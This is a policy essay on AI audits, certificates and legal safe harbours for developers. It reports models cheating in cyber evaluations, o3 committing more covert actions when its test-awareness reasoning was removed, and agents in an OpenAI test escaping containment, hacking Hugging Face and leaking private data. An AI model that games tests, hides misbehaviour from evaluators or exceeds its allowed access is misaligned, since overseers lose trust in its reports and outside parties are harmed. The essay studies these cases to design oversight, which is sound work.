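Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. It also thought the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. An expert witness could give this opinion in court and answer questions about it, but a presumption would let the developer rely on it before anyone had questioned it.

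METR warned against relying on its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them.

Models also try to cheat in other evaluators' tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

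AISI's staff read the test records so that cheating does not inflate the results they publish. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it takes time, and AISI expects that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes results misleading if the model then behaves better than it would with a customer.

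In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's o3 model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the reasoning sometimes included speculation that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed this speculation, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it into reasoning that lacked it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the results.

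If a certificate had required a rate below 20%, o3 would have passed with its original reasoning but failed once the speculation was removed. Both figures come from artificial scenarios, so neither measures how often o3 misbehaves when customers use it.

Newer models seem better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study measured how well models recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

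Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Knecht et al., 2026) reports that reasoning models behave much the same after stating that they are in a test. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test recognition in two of its models, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. In one of them, Mythos Preview, Anthropic detected unstated recognition at a rate of 6.5% and recognition stated in the written reasoning at 0.8%, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of it.

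Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings and the same tools as the developer's staff. They could then repeat the test while suppressing the signals, as Anthropic did. A standard could require this access, but the test would still depend on the evaluators finding the right signals.

An evaluator may sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model appeared to recognise the tests. A law that offered a presumption would need a rule for this situation, because otherwise the developer could hire a less cautious evaluator.

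Even a clean evaluation result can be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, the reason could be better training or better concealment, and the developer would earn its certificate in either case.

### Harm done during testing

A certificate for a released product may also not cover the developer's most dangerous activity. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. During the test, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) escaped the isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of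 the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

A certificate for the customer version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the research model. It would also have described different conditions from those in these tests, where OpenAI did not apply all its usual product safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of test.

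GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because agents using it copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the certificate named only the model, OpenAI could argue that the certificate also covered those agents. That argument would fail if the certificate named the model together with its product safeguards.

Ohio's bill would partly deal with this by protecting a company only against risks that its verifier had checked. A verifier that tested whether customers could misuse GPT-5.6 Sol would not have checked whether agents could escape from OpenAI's own tests. Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse, so it would not apply to such an escape either. Other laws should copy these limits, and cover harm done during testing only if an auditor has examined the testing environment.

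The audited company may also decide which events an auditor examines. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents posting messages and gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. OpenAI disclosed these failures itself, but a court could not assume that every developer would.

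Evaluators can cause harm too. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A developer's certificate would not show whether the evaluator took care, so a law would have to cover the evaluator's liability separately.

### What today's audits can establish

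*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's readiness dates for these levels are estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Readiness |
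|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through an outside connection, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, records and staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
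| 3 | Years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

They call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them and learn little about anything beyond the system they examined. If a presumption rested on such an audit, a developer could gain a legal advantage from its own unverified statements by having an auditor repeat them.

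Some reviews have since had greater access to companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A review like this could examine a research model that an audit of released products would miss. But METR described the exercise as a pilot, and its assessment covered only one month.

Evaluators mainly need better methods and deeper access. Cost is probably a lesser obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. A company with over $500 million in annual revenue can afford these amounts.

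*Frontier AI Auditing* lists as contributors both Ball and Weil, who disagree about protecting developers from lawsuits, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper. It recommends safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors acting in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. Its main recommendations do not include a safe harbour for developers that pass an audit.

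### Accounting was incomplete too

Supporters of a presumption can fairly reply that accounting also depends on judgement. Competent accountants give different estimates of how many customers will fail to pay and how long a machine will last. The SEC backed the Financial Accounting Standards Board when the board had issued only one standard, and this gave companies a reason to take its work seriously. If AI standards have to be complete before the law gives them any weight, developers have less reason to help complete them.

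This is persuasive for questions that a standards body can settle by choosing a rule. There is no single correct way to spread a $70,000 tax credit over a machine's life, but investors benefit if every company uses the same method. Some questions about AI tests are similar, such as how many attempts to make or whether to publish results with and without cheating. A standards body could answer them now, and legal backing would encourage developers to follow its answers.

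Adopting a test does not change whether a model can help terrorists make a nerve agent. If every developer used the same bad test, their results would be easy to compare but still wrong.

Accounting errors also tend to become apparent. If a company overstates what its customers will pay, the cash eventually fails to arrive. But a model could be in use for years before anyone attempts the attack that its tests missed. The SEC also relied less on accounting standards than a safe harbour would rely on AI evaluations, since it never presumed that accounts which followed the standards were accurate.

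### Narrower presumptions

A legislature could instead offer a presumption for duties that auditors can check against records, as they will in much of Illinois's annual audit.

Security controls are one candidate for a presumption. A standard could require a developer to keep risky tests off the internet, restrict who can copy a model and monitor what its agents do. Auditors could inspect these controls and try to defeat them. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the July incident, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A security certificate might support a presumption that the developer took reasonable steps to contain its models, but not that they would stay contained.

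OpenAI's monitoring shows why such a standard should specify where the controls apply. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. An auditor who confirmed only that OpenAI had a good monitoring system would have missed that omission. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

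Incident reporting is easier to check. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. A regulator could then presume that a developer following a similar standard had met its legal duty to report incidents. Auditors would also have to look for unrecorded incidents, which requires more access than a level 1 audit provides.

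Record keeping may be the best candidate for a presumption. If a developer stores its test records in a system that reveals later changes, a court could presume that the records are accurate unless somebody shows otherwise. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer could use the records to prove more easily that it made 200 attempts to produce attack code, and the hospital could use them to prove that three succeeded.

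Developers would gain far less from these presumptions than from Ohio's bill. The hospital could still argue that the developer was careless to release a dangerous model, even though it had followed the standard. But the developer would know in advance how to meet some of its duties, and a regulator could spend more time on questions that auditors cannot answer.

### When a certificate should expire

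Suppose an auditor certifies a model on 1 March, when the model has no internet access. On 10 April the developer lets it browse websites and run code, and two days later an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital. The model itself is the same, but the auditor never tested what it could do with those tools. Changes to a model's filters or standing instructions can matter too.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and lapse when those conditions materially change. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI model's abilities should require a new audit.

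The auditor could approve in advance a list of routine repairs that would leave the certificate in force. If every change suspended it, a developer might delay repairing a faulty filter. The auditor should approve the list because a developer deciding which changes were material would have a reason to find very few. New tools, new model versions and weaker safeguards would suspend the affected part of the certificate until the auditor had tested them. In a lawsuit, the developer should have to prove that the system involved matched the certified one, because it has the records.

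A certificate can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. If researchers publish a new way around a model's safeguards in May, a test from March no longer shows how well those safeguards work. Each certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well. A certificate for incident reporting could reasonably last a year, since a company's procedures change slowly. One for resistance to misuse in cyberattacks should probably last only a few months, and end sooner if a serious new method of attack appears.
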